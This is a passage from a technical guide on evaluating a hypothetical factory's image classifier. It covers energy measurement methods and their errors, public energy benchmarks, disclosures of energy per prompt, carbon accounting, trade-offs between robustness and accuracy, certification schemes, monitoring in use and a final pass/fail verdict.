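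The usual protection is a limit on the time or the number of tokens per request. With a limit of ten times the normal work, the server in the example would be busy only 54.5% of the time. The limit also cuts off legitimate requests that need more work, so testers have to keep it on when they measure accuracy and count every unfinished answer as wrong.

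## Measuring energy use

A model that answers in time can still use too much electricity. The invented factory allows at most 2 joules per image, measured at the socket for the whole computer while the production line runs at normal speed. Testers can get an energy reading from software within minutes, but on one workstation a popular program gave readings 20 to 30% too low, an error large enough to pass a model that should fail.

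### Power, energy and the measurement boundary

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. Its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. Energy per inference is the energy a system uses during a test divided by the number of answers it gives, which comes to

$$\text{energy per inference} = \frac{\text{average power}}{\text{answers per second}}$$

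Suppose the factory's graphics processor draws 300 W while the computer classifies 200 images a second. The processor then uses 1.5 joules per image, well within the limit. But a meter at the socket shows 420 W, because the main processor, memory and fans also draw power, and the power supply loses some electricity as heat. The whole computer uses 2.1 joules per image, which is over the limit, so the system fails.

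Both figures are correct, but the first covers only the chip and the second covers the whole computer. A third common measurement boundary is the data centre, which adds cooling and power conversion. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) gives a PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres. The industry average for 2020 was 1.58. The factory's 2.1 joules would become 2.3 in a Google data centre and 3.3 in an average one.

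Energy per image depends on whether the computer processes images one at a time or in batches. A computer processing one image at a time might draw 200 W at the socket and process 40 images a second, which is 5 joules per image. Batching uses less energy per image but increases latency, so testers have to measure energy and latency with the same settings.

A computer also draws power while idle. If parts arrived at only 20 a second, a computer that can handle 40 would be idle half the time. At 200 W when busy and 100 W when idle, it would average 150 W, or 7.5 joules per part. Even if the model took no time to run, idling would use 5 joules per part. The whole computer could average no more than 40 W to meet the criterion at that rate, so the factory would need a smaller computer more than a faster model.

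### Three ways to get a figure

The quickest way to estimate energy use is to multiply the chip's rated power by the running time. The rating is usually the thermal design power, which is the amount of heat the cooling has to remove. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) warn in *MLPerf Power* that this rating often greatly overstates the power a chip draws in typical work. The rating printed on a power supply is no better, since it includes a margin for spikes. The method can also underestimate energy use because it leaves out the rest of the computer.

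The second method uses software that reads sensors built into the chips. The program takes a power reading $P_t$ at short intervals $\Delta t$ and adds up the results:

$$E \approx \sum_t P_t\,\Delta t$$

CodeCarbon, a widely used free program, measures the energy use of the graphics processor and the main processor through built-in sensors and estimates the memory's share. It needs no extra equipment, but it can't measure the energy used by the fans, the power supply or attached devices on most computers, which have no sensors for them.

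A meter between the plug and the socket measures all of this, and a simple one costs less than €10. It can't separate the model from other programs on the same machine, so testers should shut those down. They also can't use one on a rented server in someone else's building. Cheap meters have coarse displays. If the smallest step is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour, or 3,600 joules, the factory's computer uses that much in under nine seconds. A ten-minute run uses 252,000 joules, which keeps the rounding error below 1.5%.

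### Testing the estimates against a meter

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran all three methods side by side on one workstation with a single graphics processor. He tested 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, ranging from 2 million to 23 billion parameters. The classifiers labelled ImageNet pictures for two minutes, and the language models answered prompts for 15 minutes. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each run, and he averaged the results of three runs.

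For the first method, he assumed a constant 300 W, the figure that a popular online calculator lists for the chip. The resulting estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. They were too high for small models, which did not keep the chip busy, and too low for large ones, including a language model that drew 534 W at the socket. They were most accurate for mid-sized models, which happened to draw about 300 W.

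CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models better, but it consistently underestimated energy use by 20 to 30%. It is therefore usable for choosing which of two models uses less energy on one machine, but unsuitable for checking a limit in joules. When the classifiers ran on the main processor alone, the errors of both estimates, in joules per 1,000 images, were more than ten times as large in nearly every case. The percentage errors may have grown less, because the same job takes longer on a main processor.

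The percentage needed to correct CodeCarbon's readings depends on the machine. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100 graphics processors and trained image networks on it. CodeCarbon was only 10.3% off, partly because two errors largely cancelled out. It estimated the memory's power draw at 750 W, based on 3 W for every 8 GB, when the memory drew 12 W. The sensors also missed the power drawn by the rest of the server, which was 783 W when idle and 941 W under a stress test. On a server with less memory, CodeCarbon could have been much further off.

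Kocher and colleagues suggest calibrating each machine instead. The tester measures the whole server's power when idle and when busy, subtracts what the chip sensors report, and adds the difference to later sensor readings. This reduced the largest error to 8.9%, or to 6.6% when they calibrated with a load similar to the real one. Many servers can report their own total power, so the tester may not need a separate meter.

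### Sensors that miss most of the running time

The chip readings can also be wrong. Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-Time Power Measurements*, 2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA graphics processors from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched each chip between high and low power in a regular pattern, then checked whether the sensor readings followed it. They also measured the current with an external meter for the cards in their laboratory.

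On the A100 and H100, two chips that many data centres use for AI, the power sensor's instantaneous reading updates every 100 ms but covers only the last 25 ms. Suppose a chip draws 400 W for the first half of every 100 ms and 100 W for the second half, an average of 250 W. The software reports 400 W (60% too high) if the 25 ms window always falls in the first half, and 100 W (60% too low) if it always falls in the second. The user can't choose where the window falls, because the sensor starts its cycle when the computer boots. A longer test doesn't reduce the error as long as the workload stays in step with the sensor, so measurements of regular work, such as classifying a part every 50 ms, are particularly at risk.

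Yang and colleagues propose four corrections:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
2. If the sensor has gaps, insert eight short pauses between the repetitions, so that the window falls on different parts of the work. They used pauses of 25 ms.
3. Repeat the whole measurement four times, with a random wait before each.
4. Discard the readings from the start, when the sensor has not caught up, and shift the rest to allow for its delay.

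Yang and colleagues tested their measurement method on nine real workloads, including image classification, using an A100 and a gaming card. The average error in measured energy fell from 39% to 5%. Most of the remaining error came from small differences between the electrical components on each card. NVIDIA's documentation gives the sensor's accuracy as ±5 W, but Yang and colleagues found an error of about ±5%, which is 35 W for a chip drawing 700 W. The error is nearly constant for any one card, so it matters little when a developer compares two models on the same card, but it can mislead a buyer who compares figures from different cards.

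The software can also fail to collect readings. Kocher and colleagues set NVIDIA's command-line tool to take ten readings a second. In 39% of the training passes, which lasted about 12 seconds on average, the tool took no more than ten readings in total. Reading the sensor through the underlying software library instead fixed the problem. Missing readings are easy to detect by counting the readings after each run.

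For the factory, even a perfect chip reading would leave out 120 of the 420 watts. The factory's criterion applies to power measured at the socket, so the testers should use a meter there and keep the chip readings for finding which part of the program uses the most energy.

### Public energy benchmarks

Three public benchmarks compare the energy use of models or computers. They have different boundaries, so their results can't be mixed.

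| | MLPerf Power | ML.ENERGY | AI Energy Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Computers running set models | Models and settings | Models |
| Energy measured | Whole system | Graphics processor | Graphics processor |
| Hardware | Any that a company submits | H100 and B200 in the latest version | H100 only |

MLPerf Power adds energy measurement to the MLPerf speed tests. For most computers that run trained models, an approved power analyser records the electricity entering the whole system. Each measurement lasts at least 60 seconds, so shorter jobs run in a loop. Dividing samples per second by power in watts gives the result in samples per joule. The factory's computer achieves 200/420, or 0.48 samples per joule, and would need 0.5. For training on large clusters, where separate meters are impractical, companies use their own monitoring systems and may estimate the power of network switches.

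The boundary leaves out shared cooling and the preparation of the input data. Tschand and colleagues exclude PUE because an efficient building could make an inefficient computer look better, and because outsiders can't easily verify a company's PUE. This makes sense for comparing computers, but a company that wants to know its electricity bill has to include the building's energy use. The factory also has to include the energy used by the software that crops each picture, which its own criterion covers and this benchmark would not.

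Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 results from 60 systems. Efficiency on two language models improved more than a hundredfold in about a year, while progress on older tests had levelled off. On comparable hardware, software changes increased samples per joule by up to 28% while lowering performance by less than 1%, and lower-precision arithmetic increased samples per joule by up to 70%. The factory needs only a 5% improvement, so it could try such changes before buying a new computer. If it changes the arithmetic, it has to repeat the robustness tests on the new version of the model.

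Headline results from MLPerf are usually about speed. In the September 2026 round, NVIDIA reported that its new Vera Rubin system had up to 3.7 times the throughput of the previous one. The new system uses less energy per answer only if it draws less than 3.7 times the power.

ML.ENERGY, from the University of Michigan, helps developers find the most energy-efficient way to run a generative model. As *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes, the user chooses a model, a set of requests and several settings, such as the type of chip and the maximum batch size. The software measures time and energy for each combination. The user then enters a latency limit, and the software picks the combination that meets it with the least energy. This shows the trade-off between batching and waiting time. Version 3.0 of the public leaderboard, released in February 2026, added reasoning tasks and models such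 as GPT OSS and DeepSeek R1 (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026). The leaderboard covers only models whose parameters are public. The University of Michigan (2026) notes that outsiders can't use the software to measure proprietary models in private data centres, although companies can use it to measure their own.

The AI Energy Score, hosted by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives each model a star rating. Hugging Face accepts only results from H100 chips, so differences in hardware can't distort the ranking. The test runs one prompt at a time. This is fair to all the models but probably overstates the energy per prompt of a busy service, which batches its requests. Elsworth and colleagues show how much the measurement method affects the results. In two sets of published measurements, the same 70-billion-parameter model used about 1.7 Wh and about 0.28 Wh per prompt.

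In the project's December 2025 results, reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average over 1,000 prompts than models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off (Fortune, 2025). A buyer who measures a model with reasoning off and then deploys it with reasoning on could underestimate its energy use by far more than any sensor error.

For agents, energy per prompt is a poor measure because one task can take many prompts. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software engineering tasks. The teams used 6.36 times as much energy on average and took about six times as long, but their average accuracy was higher on only one task, which was finding security flaws. A fairer measure is energy per successful task, which is the energy per attempt divided by the success rate. If a team used 6.36 times the energy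 and raised the success rate from 70% to 80% (invented rates), each success would still use 5.6 times as much energy.

### What developers report per prompt

Someone who uses a model on its developer's servers can't measure its energy use directly and has to rely on the developer's figures. Elsworth and colleagues at Google published a detailed account of energy use for the company's Gemini assistant and collected figures from two competitors.

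| Developer | Type of prompt | Reported figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, narrow boundary | Median text prompt, May 2025 | 0.10 Wh | AI chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres |
| Google, full boundary | Median text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | AI chips 0.14, main processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, building 0.02 |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT prompt, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
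| Mistral | Answer of 400 tokens, July 2025 | 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent | Life-cycle assessment of one model |

Google's two figures are for the same product in the same month, but one is 2.4 times the other. The larger figure includes idle machines because a service has to keep spare computers running for sudden peaks in demand and breakdowns. Both figures leave out training, users' devices and the networks that carry the prompts.

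The table doesn't show that ChatGPT uses more energy than Gemini, because OpenAI did not explain what it counted, and its figure is an average while Google's is a median. To calculate the median, Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by their average energy per prompt and report the average for the model that answers the middle prompt. A small share of very demanding prompts hardly affects the median. If 95 of 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh and five use 10 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is 0.73 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give only a third of the total. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but a buyer needs the mean to predict total consumption.

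Energy figures go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. A disclosure that gives neither the month nor the model is therefore of little use.

When a developer publishes no energy data, buyers can estimate energy use from the model's size and the length of its answers. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, checked one such calculator, EcoLogits, against CodeCarbon in 31 runs of models on known hardware. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, but individual ratios ranged from 0.3 to 9.1. The worst underestimates came from tasks with very long documents and very short answers, because EcoLogits leaves out the energy used to read the input. It is therefore least reliable for uses such as an agent that reads suppliers' long emails and replies "accept" or "reject". CodeCarbon may also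 underestimate energy use, so the real underestimates could be larger.

### When to include training

Training happens once and its energy can be spread over all the answers the model will ever give. If $E_{\text{train}}$ is the energy for training and $N$ the number of answers, the full cost per answer is

$$E = E_{\text{use}} + \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{N}$$

Suppose training the factory's model took 50 kilowatt-hours, or 180 million joules. Spread over 100 million images, training adds 1.8 joules per image to the 2.1 joules for running the model. Spread over a billion images, it adds only 0.18 joules per image.

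The energy figure should include training when someone is deciding whether to build a model, choosing between a new model and an existing one, or planning to retrain often, because training energy can change the decision. If adversarial training takes nine times the computation and therefore nine times the energy, training the hardened model would add 16.2 joules per image when spread over 100 million images. The developer should also count the energy used by failed experiments and discarded versions, since the final model would not exist without them.

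Tests of whether a computer stays within its power limit or how long a battery lasts should exclude training energy, because it was used elsewhere. The factory's criterion rightly excludes it, since it covers only the computer on the line. Reports should give training energy and energy in use separately, because $N$ is a forecast, and a provider who expects ten times as many users can make the training share look ten times smaller. The AI Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models appears to cover only training energy.

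### From energy to carbon

Carbon emissions depend on how much electricity a model uses and where that electricity comes from. They equal the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply, in grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Fischer's experiments used 20.04 kilowatt-hours. At 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, his figure for Germany, they caused about 7.6 kg of emissions. Running the same experiments on a cleaner grid would have caused lower emissions without making the models more efficient.

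Emissions figures also depend on the accounting method. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, while a market-based one gives a company credit for the clean electricity it has bought. For 2024, Google's two figures were 345 and 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, respectively. Its median prompt uses 0.24 Wh, so it causes 0.083 grams of emissions by the location-based method and 0.023 grams by the market-based one. Google uses the market-based method and adds 0.010 grams, mainly for making the hardware, to reach its published figure of 0.03 grams.

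A model that wastes energy can still have a low carbon figure, and that figure can improve because the company signed a new electricity contract. A buyer should first ask for the energy figure and its measurement boundary, then for the carbon intensity and accounting method used to convert it. Without that information, a buyer can't convert Mistral's carbon figure of 1.14 grams back into watt-hours.

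## Combining the measurements in one verdict, and keeping it valid

The hypothetical factory can test noise, attacks, latency and energy one at a time, but it has to accept or reject the model as a whole. The properties also affect each other. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but usually lowers clean accuracy, and lower-precision arithmetic saves energy but can make a model more sensitive to noise. Whoever gives the verdict has to decide which trade-offs are acceptable, and repeat some of the tests whenever the model, the computer or the factory changes.

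### What robustness costs in accuracy

In the small CIFAR-10 network that Amini and colleagues measured, adversarial training cut clean accuracy by almost ten percentage points. A buyer has to choose between accuracy and robustness if such a loss is unavoidable, but can reasonably ask for both if it comes from poor training methods.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for one kind of artificial data. Each input has one reliable feature, which agrees with the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are barely related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the right label. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses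 it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, a tiny change compared with the feature's natural variation, makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

No cleverer classifier can escape this. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must overrule the reliable feature in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attacker then takes an input whose reliable feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result is indistinguishable from the cases in which the classifier overrules the reliable feature, so it gives the wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean error is at most $\delta$,

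$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With 96% clean accuracy the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both measures.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

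The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The factory's model has a clean error of 4% and a boundary error of 42%, which add up to 46%. Zhang and colleagues developed a training method, TRADES, that penalises both errors and lets the developer set their relative weight. They also give an example in which reducing clean error and reducing boundary error conflict completely. If the labels alternate in stripes no wider than the perturbation bound, a classifier that gets every clean input right fails on every attacked one.

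*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart classes are in real image datasets, using the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual bound of 0.031 on changes to an image. When classes are at least twice the bound apart, a classifier that assigns every image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust, because no permitted change can bring another class closer. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy in robust networks. The robust networks they examined did much better on training images than on new ones, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap.

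Their ideal classifier requires knowledge of every picture that could belong to each class, but a training procedure has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a formal version of this objection. For the tasks it constructs, a fully robust classifier exists and a simple procedure can learn a perfectly accurate one, but this does not guarantee that any procedure can learn the robust one from the available data.

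Newer results suggest that better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, though nobody has eliminated it. *Auto-ART* lists two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and almost the same robust accuracy (63.38% and 63.89%), but with clean accuracies of 87.50% and 93.69%. Bunzel still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy when comparing robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture.

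Part of that loss may come from training with strong attacks on images where they add little robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the training images that an attack could cause the model to misclassify with a tenth of the usual bound. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected the finished model's robustness, and a suitable setting improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images removed much of the robustness. A buyer should expect a hardened model to lose some clean accuracy and ask how much, since two suppliers' models with the same robust accuracy can differ by six points in clean accuracy.

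### What compression does to robustness

Developers compress models to save time, memory and energy. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of them. Both produce a different model, and the evidence on its robustness is mixed.

*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites ImageNet experiments in which models quantized to fewer bits were more robust to attacks but less robust to natural corruptions. The improvement against attacks needs checking with an adaptive attack, because rounding can mask gradients. For pruning, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes two studies with opposite results. In one, heavy removal of the smallest parameters kept clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness to attack. In the other, removing larger structures from ordinarily trained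 networks improved robustness to attack. The same paper cites evidence that adversarially trained models are more sensitive to parameter changes than ordinary ones, so compressing them calls for extra care.

A supplier therefore can't predict the direction of the change from the type of compression, so the factory has to test the compressed version.

### Three ways to decide

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times, each with a different weight on robustness. The table shows six of the ten versions, with three overall scores for each. A 90/10 score, for example, is 90% of the clean accuracy plus 10% of the robust accuracy. The robust figures come from a 20-step PGD attack, so they are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

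| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Score 50/50 | Score 80/20 | Score 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.3% | 26.5% | 58.9 | 78.4 | **84.8** |
| 89.6% | 37.7% | 63.6 | **79.2** | 84.4 |
| 87.0% | 44.7% | 65.8 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| 85.2% | 48.2% | 66.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| 83.8% | 49.7% | **66.7** | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| 81.7% | 50.6% | 66.2 | 75.5 | 78.6 |

The factory uses a threshold for each property. If a buyer of these networks required 85% clean and 45% robust accuracy, one version of the ten would pass. If the buyer raised the robust accuracy threshold to 50%, none would. Thresholds are easy to check and prevent a good result on one property from hiding a bad result on another, but they ignore how far a model is above or below the line. Adding more thresholds also makes it more likely that a good model will be rejected. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only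 a 66% chance of passing them all.

A weighted score always produces a winner, but the winner depends on the weights, and the three sets of weights in the table give three different winners. With equal weights, the top two versions are less than 0.03 points apart, while clean accuracy varies by about 0.4 points between training runs, so chance decides their order. Weights are easier to defend when they stand for something measurable. For example, if attackers alter 10% of the pictures, the 90/10 score is the expected accuracy.

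Scores are riskier when the properties have different units. Suppose the factory divided each result by its criterion (or, for energy, the criterion by the result) and averaged the four ratios. A model that exactly met the noise and latency criteria, used half the permitted energy and failed under every attack would score (1 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1, which looks like a pass.

The third approach uses no weights. It removes every dominated model, meaning one that another model matches or beats on every property and beats on at least one. The remaining models form the non-dominated set, or Pareto front. Nobody can reasonably object to removing a dominated model, but the method often removes very little. All ten of Zhang and colleagues' versions remain, because each gain in robustness comes with some loss of accuracy. A buyer who measures more properties is more likely to find that every model is best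 at something.

The rules work best in sequence. Thresholds come first, because they set the minimum the application needs. The buyer then discards the dominated models among those that pass, and chooses between the rest by cost or by weights that everyone can see. The table helps with that last choice by showing how much clean accuracy is lost for each gain in robustness. Moving from the first version to the second loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 11 points of robustness, while moving from the fifth to the sixth loses 2.1 points and gains one.

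### Letter grades and what they hide

A buyer without time to study tables may prefer a label like the ones on washing machines. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021) designed one in *The Care Label Concept* that grades a model from A to D on accuracy, robustness, runtime, memory and energy. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet. The attack column gives, in millionths, the largest L∞ change that left accuracy almost unchanged.

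| | Accuracy | Operations per image | Attack tolerated | Energy per image on the main processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.43 billion | 0.24 | 0.51 J |
| VGG11 | 69.0% | 15.23 billion | 15.62 | 5.99 J |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 3.64 billion | 0.12 | 1.50 J |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.0% | 0.45 billion | 0.49 | 1.20 J |

The measurements support testing on real hardware. MobileNetV3 needs about an eighth of ResNet-18's operations, yet it took 28 ms per image on the main processor, compared with 31 ms for ResNet-18. AlexNet needs three times as many operations as MobileNetV3 but took only 10.5 ms. Morik and colleagues suspect MobileNetV3 was slow because they ran it without optimising it for the platform.

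They also write that MobileNetV3 uses more energy than ResNet-18, but in their measurements it used 0.3 joules less per image. MobileNetV3 did use far more energy in training, 35.13 kilowatt-hours against 6.55, and would have to classify about 340 million images to make up the difference.

The grades are less useful than the measurements. Morik and colleagues divide the results for each property into four equal groups and give the best group an A. With four models, each letter normally goes to one model, so the grade is only a rank. MobileNetV3 is second in energy use per image, behind AlexNet. If AlexNet were removed from the comparison, MobileNetV3 would rank first with the same energy use. A supplier could therefore improve a product's label by comparing it with weaker models.

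A rank also can't show whether the best model is good enough. VGG11 ranks first for attack tolerance, at 15.62 millionths. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1/250 of a brightness step, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The factory's bound of 4/255 is a thousand times larger. An A for attack tolerance would therefore mislead most buyers, even though the measure is strict. The procedure keeps halving the bound until accuracy falls by no more than about 0.01%, so the most fragile images determine the result.

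Morik and colleagues conclude from ResNet-18's grades of C and D that nobody should use it where safety matters. The grades can't support that conclusion, though it may well be right, because they show only that other models did better. Fixed grade boundaries would solve both problems. An A could require, for example, at least 60% robust accuracy at 4/255, even if no current product earned it. The label should also show the measured value beside the letter.

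MobileNetV3 beats ResNet-18 on every property the study measured except memory in use and training energy, so a buyer who cares about neither has no reason to choose ResNet-18. AlexNet stays in the non-dominated set because it uses the least energy per image, even though it misclassifies more than 40% of images. An accuracy threshold would have removed it.

### Certifying the data, the training and the model

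A verdict can also combine different kinds of evidence about one property. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, propose certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. For each, the certifier specifies the property, what to examine and how to collect evidence. A property's definition has to include how to verify it, because "robust" means little until someone states how to create the attacks used to test it.

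Their example is a program that detects malware from measurements of a computer's performance and has to withstand attackers who disguise those measurements.

| Part | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted to mislead the model | None found | Pass |
| Training process | Adversarial training and randomised smoothing | Neither used | Fail |
| Model | Detects more than 95% of disguised malware | Detected 0% | Fail |

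The developer learns from the three results that the data are probably sound and that the training needs to change. Anisetti and colleagues would let the certifier either issue a certificate for each part that passes or merge the three results by rules fixed in advance.

Separate certificates are risky because the maker of this detector could advertise certified robustness based on its training data, even though the product misses all disguised malware. Checking the training process is also a poor substitute for testing the model, since a developer can run adversarial training with an attack too weak to make the model more robust. Any certificate should therefore require the model itself to pass, and the checks on data and process should be used to explain its result.

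The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX developed a broader scheme in a project that ran from November 2022 to December 2024, according to ZHAW's *certAInty*. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The team derived objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidelines. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, such as a document, a procedure or a technical test. The 2024 version has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. For each customer, the certifier copies the scheme into a project-management program, selects the relevant objectives and records the evidence for each. ZHAW reports that CertX now uses the scheme for its assessments.

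This makes it hard to forget a requirement but leaves the hardest decisions open. *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, by Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, uses the example of a model that detects vehicles on construction sites. The team set the goal "arbitrarily" at more than 90% precision (the share of detections that are correct), averaged over seven types of vehicle. They trained the model until it passed 90% on the validation images. On the test images, the seven published figures average 87%, so the model misses its goal, though the paper doesn't draw that conclusion. The team then tested the model with fog, rain, dust and other disturbances but left the target ranges for a later step, which means a certifier could choose them to fit the results.

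A verdict also needs usable error margins. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues tested a skin-lesion classifier with noise and changes in brightness. With the stronger combination of the two, they report 67.5% accuracy, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 35 points. That interval runs from 32.5% to an impossible 102.5%, so it is too wide to show whether the model meets any realistic threshold.

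Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted method exists for combining separate risks into one assessment. Their scheme is best understood as a way to organise evidence, so the certifier still needs a decision rule and thresholds from a risk analysis.

### When a verdict lapses

A verdict applies to one version of a model, on one computer, under the test conditions. When one of these changes, some of the evidence usually remains valid, so the testers need not repeat every test. The table shows how changes affect each kind of result for an image classifier.

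| Change | Noise and attack tests | Robustness proofs | Latency and energy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights (parameters) | Lapse | Lapse | Need a short check |
| Lower precision | Lapse | Lapse | Lapse |
| New processor, driver or library | Need a check that answers match | Need rechecking | Lapse |
| New camera, lighting or parts | Lapse | Hold only for the old images | Usually stand |
| Faster production line | Stand, unless the pictures change | Stand | Lapse |
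| Stronger attack | Attack test lapses | Stand | Stand, unless the attack slows the model |

Retraining a classifier has little effect on its speed because the network still performs the same operations. But a language model needs a full latency and energy test after retraining because it may write longer answers.

A robustness proof covers every change within the bound, so new attacks don't invalidate it, but it no longer applies if the model's weights change, because it was calculated from the old ones. An attack test can become out of date even if the product stays the same. When the attack on the dummy-label defence halved one model's measured robust accuracy, any certificate based on the old figure would have become wrong. An approval based on attack tests should therefore have an expiry date, and someone should be responsible for following new attacks. A rejection doesn't need an expiry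 date, because a stronger attack can only lower the score.

Software can catch many changes. In the Swiss scheme, any change to the model's code or data starts a new round of training and tests, and the system stores every version, so a developer can't quietly ship an untested update. Because these routine checks reuse the same images, the factory should draw new ones before it renews an approval.

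When a new version replaces an old one, the testers should also compare the two versions' answers image by image. If the new version corrects 300 old errors and makes 300 new ones, the score stays the same, but the new errors may all be missed cracks.

### Monitoring in use

Some changes are unplanned, such as lamps fading, lenses getting dirty or suppliers altering their parts. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring after a system enters service.

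The factory can monitor response times and power use directly. It can also record the brightness and noise of the pictures and the share of parts that the model classifies as cracked. If the noise rises above the 0.08 in the criterion, the claim no longer covers the conditions in which the model is operating, even if nobody has noticed an error. The factory can take all these measurements without labelling any pictures, but they don't show whether the model's answers are right.

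To find out whether the model's error rate has risen, inspectors have to check a random sample of parts. Suppose the model normally gets 4% of parts wrong and inspectors check 400 a week, so they expect 16 errors. If they raise an alarm at 26 or more, they will get a false alarm in about one week in 100. If the error rate doubles to 8%, they have an almost 90% chance of detecting it in the first week.

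Missed cracks are harder to monitor this way because most parts are sound. If 4% of parts are cracked, a sample of 400 contains only about 16 cracked ones. The factory can put 100 parts with known cracks on the belt each week and count how many the model finds. It should vary these parts, or the test will show only that the model still recognises the same 100 cracks.

Monitoring is weakest against attackers. A successful attack produces a picture that the model classifies as sound and that looks like thousands of others in the records. Random inspection may find it, but only if the attacker alters many pictures. Monitoring therefore can't replace the attack test, though any altered picture that inspectors find should trigger a new attack test.

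### The verdict on the part-sorting model

The factory requires the model to meet all four criteria. These are the results from the earlier calculations, all of them invented.

| Property | Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | At least 90% accuracy | 91%, lower confidence bound 90.5% | Pass |
| Robustness to attack | At least 60% robust accuracy | 54%, upper confidence bound 56.6% | Fail |
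| Latency | 99% of answers within 50 ms | 98% | Fail |
| Energy use | At most 2 J per image | 2.1 J | Fail |

The factory rejects the model. The three failures differ in how serious they are and in how easily the supplier can repair them.

The energy failure is the smallest. The computer draws 420 watts, 20 more than the criterion allows at the same speed. Over a year of continuous use, the extra power would come to about 175 kilowatt-hours, which costs little. If the factory set the limit to save money, it could reasonably relax it, with a dated explanation. But if it set the limit because the computer sits in a sealed cabinet that overheats above 400 watts, the computer still fails the criterion.

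The supplier may be able to fix both energy and latency without changing the model, for example by making the software more efficient and moving a program that interrupts it to another machine. The noise result would then remain valid, provided the new set-up gives the same answers. Lower precision would also save energy, but it would require repeating the noise test, which the model passed by only 50 images out of 10,000.

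Fixing the attack failure requires a new model. Adversarial training might raise robust accuracy above 60%, but the noise test would have to be repeated on the new weights, and clean accuracy would probably fall. Because the factory has no criterion for clean accuracy, a retrained model could drop from 96% to 92% on ordinary pictures, still pass the noise test with 91%, and be approved. It would then make twice as many errors on ordinary pictures as the model the factory rejected. The factory should decide how much clean accuracy it is willing to lose, and file that number, before the supplier starts retraining.
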